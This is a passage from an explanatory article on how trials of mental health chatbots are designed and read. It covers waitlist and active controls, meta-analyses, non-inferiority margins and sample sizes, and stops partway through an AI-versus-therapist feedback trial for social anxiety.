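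*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Wysa, a self-help app with a chatbot, among people in London who were already on an NHS waiting list for talking therapy. The researchers calculated that they needed 393 people to detect a difference of 2 points on the PHQ-9. Approval delays left them four and a half months to recruit. They screened 2,161 patients, randomised 76 and had final scores for 46, of whom only 16 were in the control group.

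Depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and by 2.59 without it. After adjustment for starting scores, the interval for the difference between groups ran from a benefit of 2.8 points to a harm of 3.4, so the trial could not rule out an effect in either direction larger than the 2 points the team cared about. Patients in both groups also had nearly six NHS therapy sessions on average during the 12 weeks. The trial therefore tested whether Wysa adds anything to therapy, which is a harder test than whether it beats waiting.

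Control groups in these trials fared very differently, even though the researchers gave them no treatment of their own:

| Trial | Control group's PHQ-9 at the start | Change | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 12 to 16 (estimated) | −2.63 | 4 |
| Wysa | 11.0 | −2.59 | 12 |
| Kai | 7.9 | +0.99 | 12 |
| Anna vs. Judith | 7.5 | +1.60 | 4 |

The best and worst results are 4.2 points apart, which is more than Therabot's advantage over its waitlist. The groups that started more depressed improved, and the milder ones got worse. Regression to the mean probably explains some of this, and therapy probably explains some of the improvement in the Wysa trial. A chatbot whose users improved by 2 points would have done 3 points better than Kai's waitlist but worse than Therabot's. Ranking chatbots by how far they beat their own waitlists is therefore close to meaningless.

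### Is a waitlist a reasonable place to start?

There is a decent case for using a waitlist in a first trial. Before Therabot, most mental health chatbots followed scripts. A few randomised trials had tested chatbots that composed at least some of their own replies, such as Emohaa in China and Elomia in Ukraine, but neither of those two trials required participants to have a diagnosis. Nobody yet knew whether Therabot helped at all or how often staff would have to intervene, and a waitlist trial can measure both with a modest number of people. Heinz, Jacobson and their colleagues on the Therabot team also dealt with one standard objection by planning similar contact for both groups, and they said that larger trials should follow.

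Hlynsson's team defends waitlists more directly. They write that without one, they might have credited their programs with improvement that came from the passage of time and from filling out questionnaires. Their own trial shows they are right. But this argument supports having some control group, not necessarily a waitlist, and the team recommends active controls for future trials.

The American Psychoanalytic Association's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* argues that ordinary mental health apps are the natural baseline for chatbots, because they do a similar job and researchers have studied them for over a decade. A waitlist comparison can't show whether a chatbot works better than those apps. It also can't separate the effect of a chatbot's techniques from the effect of spending time with it. Shoshani and colleagues estimate that users of the chatbot Kai spent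 82 minutes a week on the platform, which is longer than a typical therapy session. Kai's advantage over the waitlist may have come partly from its exercises and partly from the time users spent putting their feelings into words.

The critics' case has become stronger since early 2025, when testing a generative chatbot against no help was still useful. Several trials have now made that comparison, and another waitlist trial of a similar product would add little. Even Kai's investigators, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*, say that such a program is probably best as "an adjunct or early intervention tool".

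### Books, workbooks and ELIZA

Reading material is a slightly stronger control than a waitlist. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) randomised 70 students with symptoms of depression and anxiety to two weeks of Woebot, a scripted CBT chatbot, or to an information e-book. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. Depression fell further with Woebot, with an effect size of 0.44 according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of chatbots for young people.

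Woebot may have outperformed the e-book because people used it more. Students can open an e-book once and forget about it, while a chatbot keeps asking how they are. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes adherence as a major barrier in online CBT without a human guide, which generally works less well than guided CBT. If more use led to better results, a chatbot that held people's attention would have solved much of that problem.

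*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial that compared a generative AI therapy tool with digital workbooks containing both reading and exercises. People engaged more with the AI tool, but after six weeks their symptoms had improved no more than those of the workbook users. Within the AI group, anxiety fell more among people who used the personalised features more. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, and it may only mean that people who are getting better feel more like doing their exercises.

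Comparing a chatbot with ELIZA gives the control group a conversation without any modern technique. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, using simple rules to turn what a person types into a question or prompt. For example, "I'm worried about my mother" might produce "Tell me more about your family". Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports on a trial in which Laura Eltahawy and colleagues compared Woebot with ELIZA, the journaling app Daylio, and basic written information about mental health. They found no differences between the four groups in depression, anxiety, or positive and negative mood.

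The trial had no group that got nothing, so it cannot show whether all four options helped equally or none did and people felt better as the weeks passed. Nor does it establish that Woebot's CBT content adds nothing, since a real difference might have been too small for the trial to detect. The result fits poorly with the 2017 trial, in which Woebot did better than written information.

Two British trials ran a similar test, comparing ELIZA with MYLO, a rule-based program that asks questions to help people think a problem through. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled their results. ELIZA's users ended up slightly less depressed than MYLO's, by 0.17, but the interval ran from 0.91 in ELIZA's favour to 0.58 in MYLO's, so the result doesn't settle which program works better.

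### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

To find out whether therapeutic design matters, a trial needs a therapy chatbot, an ordinary chatbot and a group with neither. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of this kind with 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. The researchers asked 44 people to complete three sessions a week with ChatMind, an app built on solution-focused therapy, which steers people towards a small next step instead of analysing the problem. Another 60 had three conversations a week with ChatGPT, then running mostly on GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires.

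| Comparison | PHQ-9 points | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind over questionnaires only | 2.67 | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| ChatGPT over questionnaires only | 2.47 | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) |
| ChatMind over ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |

People who used a free general-purpose assistant with no therapeutic instructions benefited almost as much as those who used ChatMind. Both groups did better than the people who got nothing, so this trial avoids the ambiguity of the ELIZA result. It suggests that regular, responsive conversation about one's problems may account for most of the benefit, at least for people with no pressing need for treatment.

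The trial doesn't show that the two chatbots are equally good. The interval for the direct comparison extends to 0.46 in ChatMind's favour, which is about as large as the effect of either program compared with no help. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 400 people in each group, but Kuta's team had 44 and 60.

There are also reasons to doubt the benefit itself. It appeared on the PHQ-9 but not clearly on a second depression scale (effects of 0.25 for ChatMind and 0.12 for ChatGPT) or on measures of anxiety or well-being. Neither PHQ-9 difference reached 3.3 points, which the team cites as the smallest change that matters to patients. Dropout was heavy, with the ChatMind group losing between a third and two-thirds of its participants, depending on which of the article's figures one uses. Only 39% of that group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

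The control group wasn't entirely neutral either. Its members knew they would get ChatMind afterwards, which effectively made them a waitlist, and the researchers told them not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. That instruction keeps other chatbots out of the comparison, but it also makes the control group less like ordinary life, where someone without ChatMind could use ChatGPT instead. The comparison with a difference of 0.03 is the relevant one for that person.

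### What the meta-analyses add

Since most of these trials are small, pooling them should help. The table gives the average effects from recent reviews, with positive numbers favouring the chatbot:

| Review | Trials | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026 | 20 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
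| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Shao and colleagues, weak controls only | 3 to 4 | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the 20-trial review, which covers only generative chatbots, those that compose their replies instead of choosing them from a stored set. An effect of 0.21 corresponds to about one point on the PHQ-9, and when the reviewers used a more cautious method, the interval widened to include zero. They judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months.

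Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a larger effect on depression and almost none on anxiety. Of the ten trials they reviewed, five gave the control group a book or e-book, three used a waitlist and two used ordinary care. The reviews don't independently confirm one another, because several include the same trials.

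Results also vary widely around the average. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an average effect of 0.46 on depression, but estimated that the true effect in a new, similar setting could range from 1.50 in the chatbot's favour to 0.58 against it. Leaving out the 2017 Woebot trial removed much of the variation.

Psychotherapy's effects look smaller when the control group receives more help. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, tested whether the same is true of chatbots and found no reliable difference between passive controls, such as waitlists, and active ones. Effects were 0.20 larger against passive controls, but the gap fell to 0.07 after they adjusted for two other features of the trials.

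This is weak evidence that the comparator doesn't matter. The standard error of the 0.20 was 0.25, which gives an interval from about −0.45 to 0.85. That interval includes the gap of about 0.3 between waitlist and usual-care trials in psychotherapy. Zhang's team also applied the label "active" to routine care, which in psychotherapy trials is often close to no care, as well as to psychoeducation and self-help books. Some of the trials didn't test mental health treatment in the usual sense. In one, ChatGPT answered patients' questions before knee surgery, and in another, students practised spoken English with a chatbot and reported how anxious it made them. Most importantly, the team excluded any trial whose control group had a chatbot, so the analysis left out the toughest comparisons. Yuan's team had a similar rule.

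Shao's team analyzed the two kinds of comparison separately. Among university students, chatbots beat waitlists and other weak controls by 0.41 on depression but showed no advantage in the two trials that compared them with ELIZA. The difference is in the expected direction, but it rests on five comparisons and on different chatbots, and the team rates the evidence from the ELIZA trials as very uncertain.

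Zhang also found that chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support had effects 0.78 larger than those that mainly helped with a task. This would fit the ChatGPT result, but it may not mean that conversation matters more than technique. The task group included programs that explained anaesthesia or coached students in English, which were unlikely to do much for depression.

Most of this evidence also concerns older technology. Eight of Yuan's ten trials tested chatbots that pick stored replies, and the companies behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have since released far more capable models. Better models may well increase a therapy chatbot's advantage over no help. But they also improve general-purpose assistants, so the therapy chatbot's advantage over them could just as easily shrink.

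## How must a claim of being no worse than a clinician be tested?

A trial that finds no significant difference between a chatbot and a therapist hasn't shown that they work equally well, because it may have been too small to detect a difference.

Suppose that therapy with a clinician beats a chatbot by an effect size of 0.40, or about 2 points on the PHQ-9, and that researchers test each on 20 people. Results vary so much in groups this small that only about one in four such trials would find a significant difference. The other three would not, and someone could present any of them in a press release as proof that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. With 200 people in each group, 98% of trials would detect the difference. A developer who wants to report "no difference" would therefore do best to run a small trial.

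A non-inferiority trial removes this incentive. Before it starts, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of benefit they would still accept as "not worse". The trial then has to rule out a loss that large, which small trials can rarely do.

### Reversing the hypotheses

A superiority trial starts from the null hypothesis that two treatments are equally good and looks for evidence against it. In a non-inferiority trial, the null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin. If C is the average improvement with a clinician, T is the average improvement with the chatbot under test, and M is the margin, the hypotheses are:

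- Null: C − T ≥ M (the chatbot is worse by M or more)
- Alternative: C − T < M (any loss is smaller than M)

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains the method. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss, C − T, and compare its upper end with the margin, M. If the upper end is below M, they reject the null hypothesis and call the new treatment non-inferior. A treatment whose true loss equals the margin will pass by chance in 2.5% of trials. The guidance is for drugs, but the same logic applies to chatbots.

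With a margin of 0.25, a trial could end in any of these ways:

| Clinician's advantage (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.15 to 0.15 | Chatbot non-inferior, and no difference detected |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | Chatbot non-inferior, but significantly worse |
| −0.20 to 0.40 | Inconclusive |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Chatbot worse by more than the margin |

An interval of 0.05 to 0.20 would show that the chatbot is both worse than the clinician and non-inferior, because the loss is real but smaller than the margin. A large trial can measure the loss precisely enough to show this. If the whole interval were below zero, the chatbot would be better than the clinician and therefore also non-inferior.

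A chatbot that fails a non-inferiority test may still be as good as a clinician, because the result may be inconclusive. Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass* that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior", rather than "inferior". The trial comparing ChatMind with ChatGPT was inconclusive, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.46.

An equivalence trial has to rule out a difference larger than M in either direction, so the whole confidence interval must fall between −M and +M. Drug companies use this design to show that a generic drug matches the original. A chatbot that does better than a therapist is not a problem, so non-inferiority is usually the right test.

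### When "not worse" is good enough

Accepting a treatment that may be slightly worse makes sense only if it is better in some other way. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a drug to prevent tuberculosis, where doctors might give up a little protection for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects. A chatbot could be cheaper than a therapist, start today instead of in three months, and answer at two in the morning.

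Drug companies usually choose the design for a different reason. When an effective treatment prevents death or lasting injury, researchers can't ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. This reason applies less often to mild or moderate depression. The FDA accepts placebo groups where patients risk discomfort but no serious harm, provided the patients know what treatments are available and what delaying treatment could mean for them.

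Regulators disagree about whether practical advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA allows more flexibility for a product that is easier to tolerate or has another advantage over existing treatments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comments until the end of May 2026, rejects wider margins based on advantages that a company only assumes when it plans the trial. Under the draft, the company should first show that the product works and then demonstrate the advantage separately.

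The European approach seems better for chatbots. Round-the-clock access is worth little to people who stop using the chatbot after a week, and a trial can measure whether people stop using it. If a chatbot reaches many more people, a health service might reasonably offer it even if it is clearly worse than therapy. But the service should then say that the chatbot is worse, and not widen the margin until it counts as "no worse".

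### Where the margin comes from

The FDA derives the margin in two steps. The first is to set M1, the whole effect that the established treatment has over a placebo. A new treatment that is worse than the established one by M1 is no better than a placebo. The second is to set M2, the part of M1 that one is willing to lose, which normally serves as the margin.

Researchers have to estimate M1 from earlier trials, because a non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group. To be cautious, they use the lower end of the 95% interval instead of the average. The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks:

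- In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase saved 2.6 lives per 100 patients compared with a placebo. The lower end of the interval was 2.1, so M1 = 2.1.
- The FDA decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 = 1.05.
- The trial of reteplase therefore had to rule out more than 1.05 extra deaths per 100 patients compared with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

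Applying the same steps to psychotherapy gives very different margins, depending on which earlier trials one uses. These figures use the effects that Munder's team reported in 2022:

| Control group in earlier trials | Effect of therapy (95% interval) | M1 | M2, keeping half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 0.675 (0.565 to 0.785) | 0.565 | 0.28 |
| Care as usual, at least one criterion met | 0.324 (0.209 to 0.439) | 0.209 | 0.10 |

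A developer who treats a waitlist as equivalent to a placebo can therefore use a margin nearly three times as wide. Neither a waitlist nor an attention control is really a placebo, but using trials with attention controls may leave no margin. In the 2014 network meta-analysis of CBT, the interval for the comparison with attention controls included zero effect, so a cautious estimate of M1 would be zero.

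M2 is partly a clinical judgement. Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies found the FDA's definition vague and subjective, but the agency kept it. New heart drugs are usually required to preserve half of the existing drug's benefit, partly because a stricter requirement would make trials impractically large. For a very effective treatment, losing half of the benefit can be unacceptable. Schumi and Wittes imagine replacing a childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases with an oral one that prevents 48%. Few parents would want the new vaccine, even though it would easily beat a placebo.

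EMA's draft says that a fraction is not a clinical justification. Researchers should explain what the loss would mean to patients, and the margin should normally be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important. Kuta's team put that difference at 3.3 points on the PHQ-9, or an effect size of about 0.6. Using it as the margin would be a serious mistake, because 0.6 exceeds even the M1 of 0.565 from waitlist trials, so a chatbot could pass while being no better than waiting.

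The draft also distinguishes absolute efficacy from relative efficacy, which people often confuse. Absolute efficacy means that a treatment beats a placebo, while relative efficacy means it isn't worse than the established treatment by more than a clinically acceptable amount. Ruling out a loss of M1 supports only a claim of absolute efficacy. The FDA warns that a drug can pass a non-inferiority trial without being nearly as effective as the drug it was tested against. A chatbot company that relied on M1 could say its product works, but not that it works as well as a therapist.

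### Combining old and new trials

Any conclusion about a placebo combines two uncertain estimates, one from the earlier trials and one from the new trial. In an example from the EMA, the established treatment had beaten a placebo by 13 points, with an interval of 10 to 16. The researchers want to keep 60% of the cautious estimate, 10 points, so the margin is 4 points. In the new trial, the new treatment does 5 points better than the established one, with an interval from 1 point worse to 11 points better. The new treatment passes because 1 point worse is within the margin.

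Adding the two estimates suggests that the new treatment beats a placebo by 18 points. There are two ways to work out the uncertainty, using the standard errors of the old and new estimates, 1.53 and 3.06:

- The fixed-margin method effectively adds them: 1.53 + 3.06 = 4.59, for an interval of 9.0 to 27.0.
- The synthesis method adds their squares and takes the square root: √(1.53² + 3.06²) = 3.42, for an interval of 11.3 to 24.7.

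The fixed-margin method is more cautious, which gives some protection if the old trials are a poor guide to the new one. It also produces a margin in points on the scale, which clinicians and patients can judge for themselves, whereas the synthesis method specifies only the share of the benefit to keep.

With either method, researchers have to set the margin or the share in advance. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that a margin that is too small leaves a trial with little power, while one that is too large makes the claim meaningless. Researchers who have already seen the results can choose whichever margin suits them. The EMA therefore says it is rarely acceptable to turn a superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial once it has started. If a trial was designed to show a difference between a chatbot and a clinician and failed to do so,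 it can't be presented as proof that the chatbot is "no worse".

### Did the clinician's therapy work this time?

A non-inferiority trial can succeed because both treatments worked or because neither did. Suppose that students' depression scores fall by 3 points over a term whatever anyone does, and that the therapists in a trial add nothing. A chatbot that also adds nothing would match them, and a large enough trial would show it to be non-inferior.

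To rule this out, the trial needs assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A superiority trial demonstrates this ability by finding a difference. In a non-inferiority trial with only two groups, researchers have to infer it from earlier studies.

This is a serious problem in mental health. The FDA lists depression and anxiety among the conditions in which even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. It warns that non-inferiority trials of drugs for these conditions may therefore be uninformative. The warning is about drugs, not therapy, but the chatbot trials described earlier raise a similar concern because their untreated groups fared so differently from one another.

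A dispute about one trial shows how hard the problem is to solve afterwards. Connolly Gibbons and colleagues compared psychodynamic therapy with CBT for depression in a community clinic. Symptoms fell by at least half in only 16% of psychodynamic patients and 22% of CBT patients. Rief and Hofmann (2018), in *Some problems with non-inferiority tests in psychotherapy research*, noted that the typical rate for CBT is 53% and suspected that the therapists had delivered it poorly. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority testing in psychotherapy research*, replied that the therapists had CBT supervisors and good ratings for following the method, and that response rates are usually lower in community clinics.

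Both explanations are plausible. The 53% standard may be too high, since the rate among treated patients in the 333 depression trials was around 40%, but 22% is still low. An untreated group would have shown whether the CBT helped these patients.

EMA considers a trial that compares the new treatment, the established one and a placebo to be the best design scientifically. It advises against leaving out the placebo group when assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start. If a placebo is impossible, the only option may be to show that the new treatment is better than the old one. For many people with mild depression, a short wait followed by treatment would be acceptable. The Israeli trial of Kai included a group that waited before treatment, alongside its therapy group.

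Even if therapy worked in earlier trials, its effect may have changed. The method assumes that the established treatment works about as well in the new trial as in the trials that produced M1, which is called the constancy assumption. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. Doctors now combine them with medicines that were not in use during the original trials, so nobody knows how much benefit ACE inhibitors still add.

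The assumption can also fail when the mix of patients changes. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of a drug that cuts treatment failures by a quarter. If 80% of patients fail on a placebo, 60% will fail on the drug, a difference of 20 percentage points. If only 20% fail on a placebo, 15% will fail on the drug, a difference of 5 points. Researchers who took a margin of 20 points from the first group and used it in the second could conclude that a drug that does nothing is non-inferior.

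The same could happen with chatbots. Many therapy trials enrolled adults with diagnosed depression, while several chatbot trials enrolled people with mild symptoms, who have less room to improve. A therapist restricted to a few short text chats may also achieve less than in twelve weekly meetings, so a chatbot could match the therapist in those chats without matching ordinary therapy.

### How small losses add up

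Once a chatbot has been judged "no worse than a therapist", other developers may test their own products against it. Each new product can then be slightly worse than the last and still pass. Researchers call this biocreep in drugs and technocreep in devices.

Suppose that therapy with a clinician beats a placebo by 0.43, the average that Munder's team found in 2018 against pill placebos, psychological placebos and similar controls. Four chatbots then pass in turn with a margin of 0.25. Each was tested only against the one before and is really 0.10 worse:

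| Treatment | Tested against | True effect over placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Placebo | 0.43 |
| Chatbot A | Clinician | 0.33 |
| Chatbot B | Chatbot A | 0.23 |
| Chatbot C | Chatbot B | 0.13 |
| Chatbot D | Chatbot C | 0.03 |

Chatbot D does almost nothing, yet its developer can cite an unbroken chain of successful trials leading back to a human therapist. Those successes wouldn't need much luck, because with about 700 people per group, a chatbot that is 0.10 worse than its comparator has an 80% chance of passing. With 252 per group, it would still pass about 40% of the time, and developers who failed could try again.

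Schumi and Wittes think the danger is real but usually less serious, because the estimates will often show that a treatment still works. New products can also be better than old ones, and a newer AI model may well be. The surest protection is to keep testing against the original standard. For claims of relative efficacy, the EMA recommends comparing a new treatment with the most appropriate existing one, usually the best available. A company that updates its chatbot every few months and tests each version only against the previous one could create the same problem within a single product.

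### Why a badly run trial is more likely to pass

Mistakes in running a trial usually make the two groups look more alike. In a superiority trial this hurts the researchers, who may miss a real difference. Schumi and Wittes observe that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". In their extreme example, the treatments are mixed up so badly that half of each group gets the new one and half gets the old one. The groups will have nearly identical results, and the new treatment will probably pass however bad it is.

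People who don't use their treatment have a similar effect. Suppose a clinician beats a chatbot by 0.30 among people who stick with the treatment. If half of each group gives up after one session and does equally well either way, the difference across everyone shrinks to 0.15. A large trial could then find the chatbot non-inferior with a margin of 0.25, even though people who stuck with it did 0.30 worse. This level of dropout is realistic, since only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions.

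0.15 is a fair answer if people drop out of the trial for the same reasons and at the same rate as they abandon treatment in ordinary life. That condition fails if they leave because the questionnaires are tedious, or if the trial's therapists are unusually bad at keeping patients.

Researchers used to deal with this by also running a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who followed the treatment plan. But the people who stick with a chatbot may differ from those who stick with a therapist, so the analysis loses the balance that randomisation created. EMA's 2000 guidance gave this analysis the same importance as the analysis of all participants. The new draft says researchers should generally avoid it and analyse everyone they randomised. Slides from EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in Europe's drug industry, quote a 2024 article that also says there is "no continued role"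 for per-protocol analyses in non-inferiority trials.

Missing scores create another problem, because filling the gaps in both groups with estimates from the same pool of data makes the groups look more similar. The FDA suggests that researchers can counter this by filling the gaps on the assumption that the new treatment is worse. The bias doesn't always favor the new treatment, though, because it would hide part of a chatbot's advantage if the chatbot were better than therapy.

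Help from outside the trial can also hide a difference. Someone who does not improve with the chatbot may find a therapist and recover, and a simple analysis would credit her recovery to the chatbot. EMA's draft says that when people switch to the comparator, researchers should not just use those people's final scores. Researchers need to take similar care with extra treatment, such as an antidepressant, if people in the group given the weaker treatment use it more.

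Including people with mild symptoms can also obscure differences between treatments. Rief and Hofmann describe an anorexia trial in which psychodynamic therapy and CBT produced similar changes in weight. The trial included some people who did not meet its stricter weight criterion for anorexia, but CBT did better among those who met it. Leichsenring and colleagues doubt that poor trial conduct favours a finding of non-inferiority as often as Rief and Hofmann suggest. They cite a meta-analysis that found no link between how faithfully therapists follow a method and how well patients do. But therapists' adherence is only one aspect of trial conduct, and this finding doesn't change how dropout affects the calculation.

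### How many people does it take?

The number of people needed depends mainly on the margin. If the margin is an effect size and the two treatments are really equally good, the standard error of the difference between them is about √(2/n), where n is the number of people per group. The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. For an 80% chance of passing, the trial needs a further 0.84 standard errors of room, because the estimate will sometimes come out against the chatbot by bad luck. The margin therefore has to be at least 2.80 standard errors, which gives:

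n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

For a margin of 0.30, this is 15.68 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. The table gives the numbers for other margins, with the equivalent in PHQ-9 points if the standard deviation is 5.4:

| Margin | PHQ-9 points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.7 | 63 |
| 0.30 | 1.6 | 175 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 252 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 6,280 |

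Halving the margin quadruples the number of people a trial needs. With the margins calculated earlier from waitlist and usual-care trials, 0.28 and 0.10 (0.1045 before rounding), a trial would need about 200 and 1,440 people per group, respectively. These numbers include only people who complete the trial, so if 30% drop out, a trial with a margin of 0.25 has to start with 360 per group instead of 252.

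The formula also assumes that the chatbot is exactly as good as the clinician. With a margin of 0.25, the trial needs about 390 people per group if the chatbot is really 0.05 worse, because only 0.20 of the margin remains, and 175 if it is 0.05 better.

Testing against a wide margin costs much less, which tempts researchers to choose one. Schumi and Wittes say that investigators sometimes work out how large a trial they can afford and then look for a margin to justify it. EMA's draft calls this bad practice. If no affordable trial could rule out a loss that matters to patients, researchers should admit that they can't demonstrate non-inferiority.

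### How much loss is too much?

Psychotherapy researchers have argued for years without agreeing on a margin. The best-known dispute concerns *Psychodynamic Therapy*, a meta-analysis by Steinert, Munder and colleagues (2017) that pooled 23 trials with 2,751 patients. It compared psychodynamic therapy with established treatments, nearly always CBT, using an equivalence margin of 0.25. Psychodynamic therapy did worse by 0.153 at the end of treatment, with a 90% interval of 0.079 to 0.227. The whole interval was inside the margin, so the researchers concluded that the treatments were equivalent.

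Rief and Hofmann objected that the same interval also excludes zero, so psychodynamic therapy was significantly worse. They considered a margin of 0.25 far too generous. Commonly used medicines beat a placebo by a median of 0.37, so a treatment that fell short of them by 0.25 would keep only 32% of the benefit. For psychotherapy for depression, they estimated that 53% would be kept. They recommended that a new treatment keep at least 90% of the expected effect of the best existing one. If patients improve by 0.50 from before to after treatment, this gives a margin of 0.05.

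Leichsenring's team, which included three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, replied that a difference of 0.05, equal to 0.28 points on the Hamilton depression scale, is too small to matter. By their calculation, a trial would need 6,281 people per group to test for it, which would make non-inferiority trials of psychotherapy virtually impossible. They defended 0.25 as unusually strict, since the median margin in 332 medical trials was 0.50 and only 12% of those trials used 0.25 or less. That margin was also close to 0.24, which other researchers had proposed as the smallest important difference in depression.

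Rief and Hofmann (2018) replied in *The limitations of equivalence and non-inferiority trials* that the variety of margins in use only confirmed that there was no agreed standard. They did not think it ethical to recommend a treatment 10% or 20% less effective than the best one available, and noted that some of the margins Leichsenring's team listed would allow a loss of 30% or even 50%.

The sides disagree mainly about how much loss patients should accept, rather than about the data, and no statistical test can settle that question. With a margin of 0.25, psychodynamic therapy is equivalent to the established treatments. With a margin of 0.20, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends to 0.227. With a margin of 0.05, psychodynamic therapy is clearly worse because the whole interval lies above 0.05.

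Leichsenring's team is right that a margin of 0.05 is impractical, and hardly any patient would notice a difference of a quarter of a point. But common practice is a weak reason to accept 0.25, since other researchers may have chosen wide margins because they require fewer participants. Therapy's average benefit over placebos and similar controls is 0.43, so a loss of 0.25 would remove more than half of it.

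Rief and Hofmann's rule requires a new treatment to keep 90% of the improvement patients show from before to after the established treatment, which includes recovery that would have happened anyway. In the 333 depression trials, treated patients improved by about 1.5 on this measure, not 0.50. The rule would then give a margin of 0.15, which is much more feasible to test because it needs about 700 people per group. But a loss of 0.15 would be about a third of the 0.43 that therapy adds. The FDA's method avoids this problem by starting from the effect over a placebo.

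A margin of 0.25 can support the claim that a chatbot is not much worse than a therapist, provided that the trial also shows that the therapy worked. The stronger claim that a chatbot is as good as a therapist needs a margin closer to 0.10, which means recruiting more than 3,000 people in total. Such a trial would be expensive because it would have to pay therapists to treat half of the participants, and it could still miss rare harms.

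## How has AI done against trained clinicians?

Two randomized trials published in 2026 compared the symptoms of people helped by an AI with those of people helped by trained clinicians. In Stockholm, people who got therapy feedback from an AI did slightly worse than those who got it from a human, but the trial was too small to show whether the gap was real. In Israel, the chatbot Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but group therapy reduced it no more than waiting did. AI looks better in studies where people rate written replies, usually matching or beating therapists.

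### AI feedback inside an online therapy programme

In internet-delivered CBT, patients work through reading and exercises on their own, and a therapist writes to them about their homework. The writing takes about 20 minutes per patient per week, which limits how many people one therapist can treat. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested whether an AI could take over this job. They recruited 263 adults with social anxiety for a nine-week programme and randomly split them into six groups of 43 to 45 people:

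- AI feedback, correctly described as AI
- AI feedback, described as human
- Human feedback, correctly described as human
- Human feedback, described as AI
- The same programme with no feedback (self-help)
- A waitlist

Everyone had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment.

Patients got written feedback about once a week. Ten psychology students in their last semester of clinical training and three licensed psychologists wrote the human feedback. OpenAI models drafted the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist read every draft before it went out but never changed one. So the trial compared AI-written feedback with feedback from mostly student therapists. It tested neither an AI working without a supervisor nor a therapist talking with a patient.

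These are the average social anxiety scores on the 68-point SPIN, where lower is better:

| Group | Before | After | People who gave a final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 39.9 | 28.2 | 48 of 88 |
| Human feedback | 40.4 | 24.2 | 48 of 88 |
| Self-help | 39.5 | 24.4 | 20 of 44 |
| Waitlist | 42.7 | 40.0 | 37 of 43 |

The "after" averages leave out everyone who gave no final score, which is nearly half of the people who got feedback. The trial's main analysis also used the weekly scores of people who later dropped out. In that analysis, the AI group did 1.15 points worse than the human group, with a 95% interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. Because the interval extends past the non-inferiority margin of 3.32 points (0.30 standard deviations), the trial did not establish that AI feedback is non-inferior.

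When the team included only the 96 people with final scores and adjusted for their starting scores, the gap grew to 3.12 points, almost the whole margin. Hlynsson and colleagues trust the smaller estimate more, because people who finish a treatment may differ from people who quit. That is reasonable, but the smaller estimate also depends on the assumption that the scores people gave before they quit are a good guide to how they ended up.

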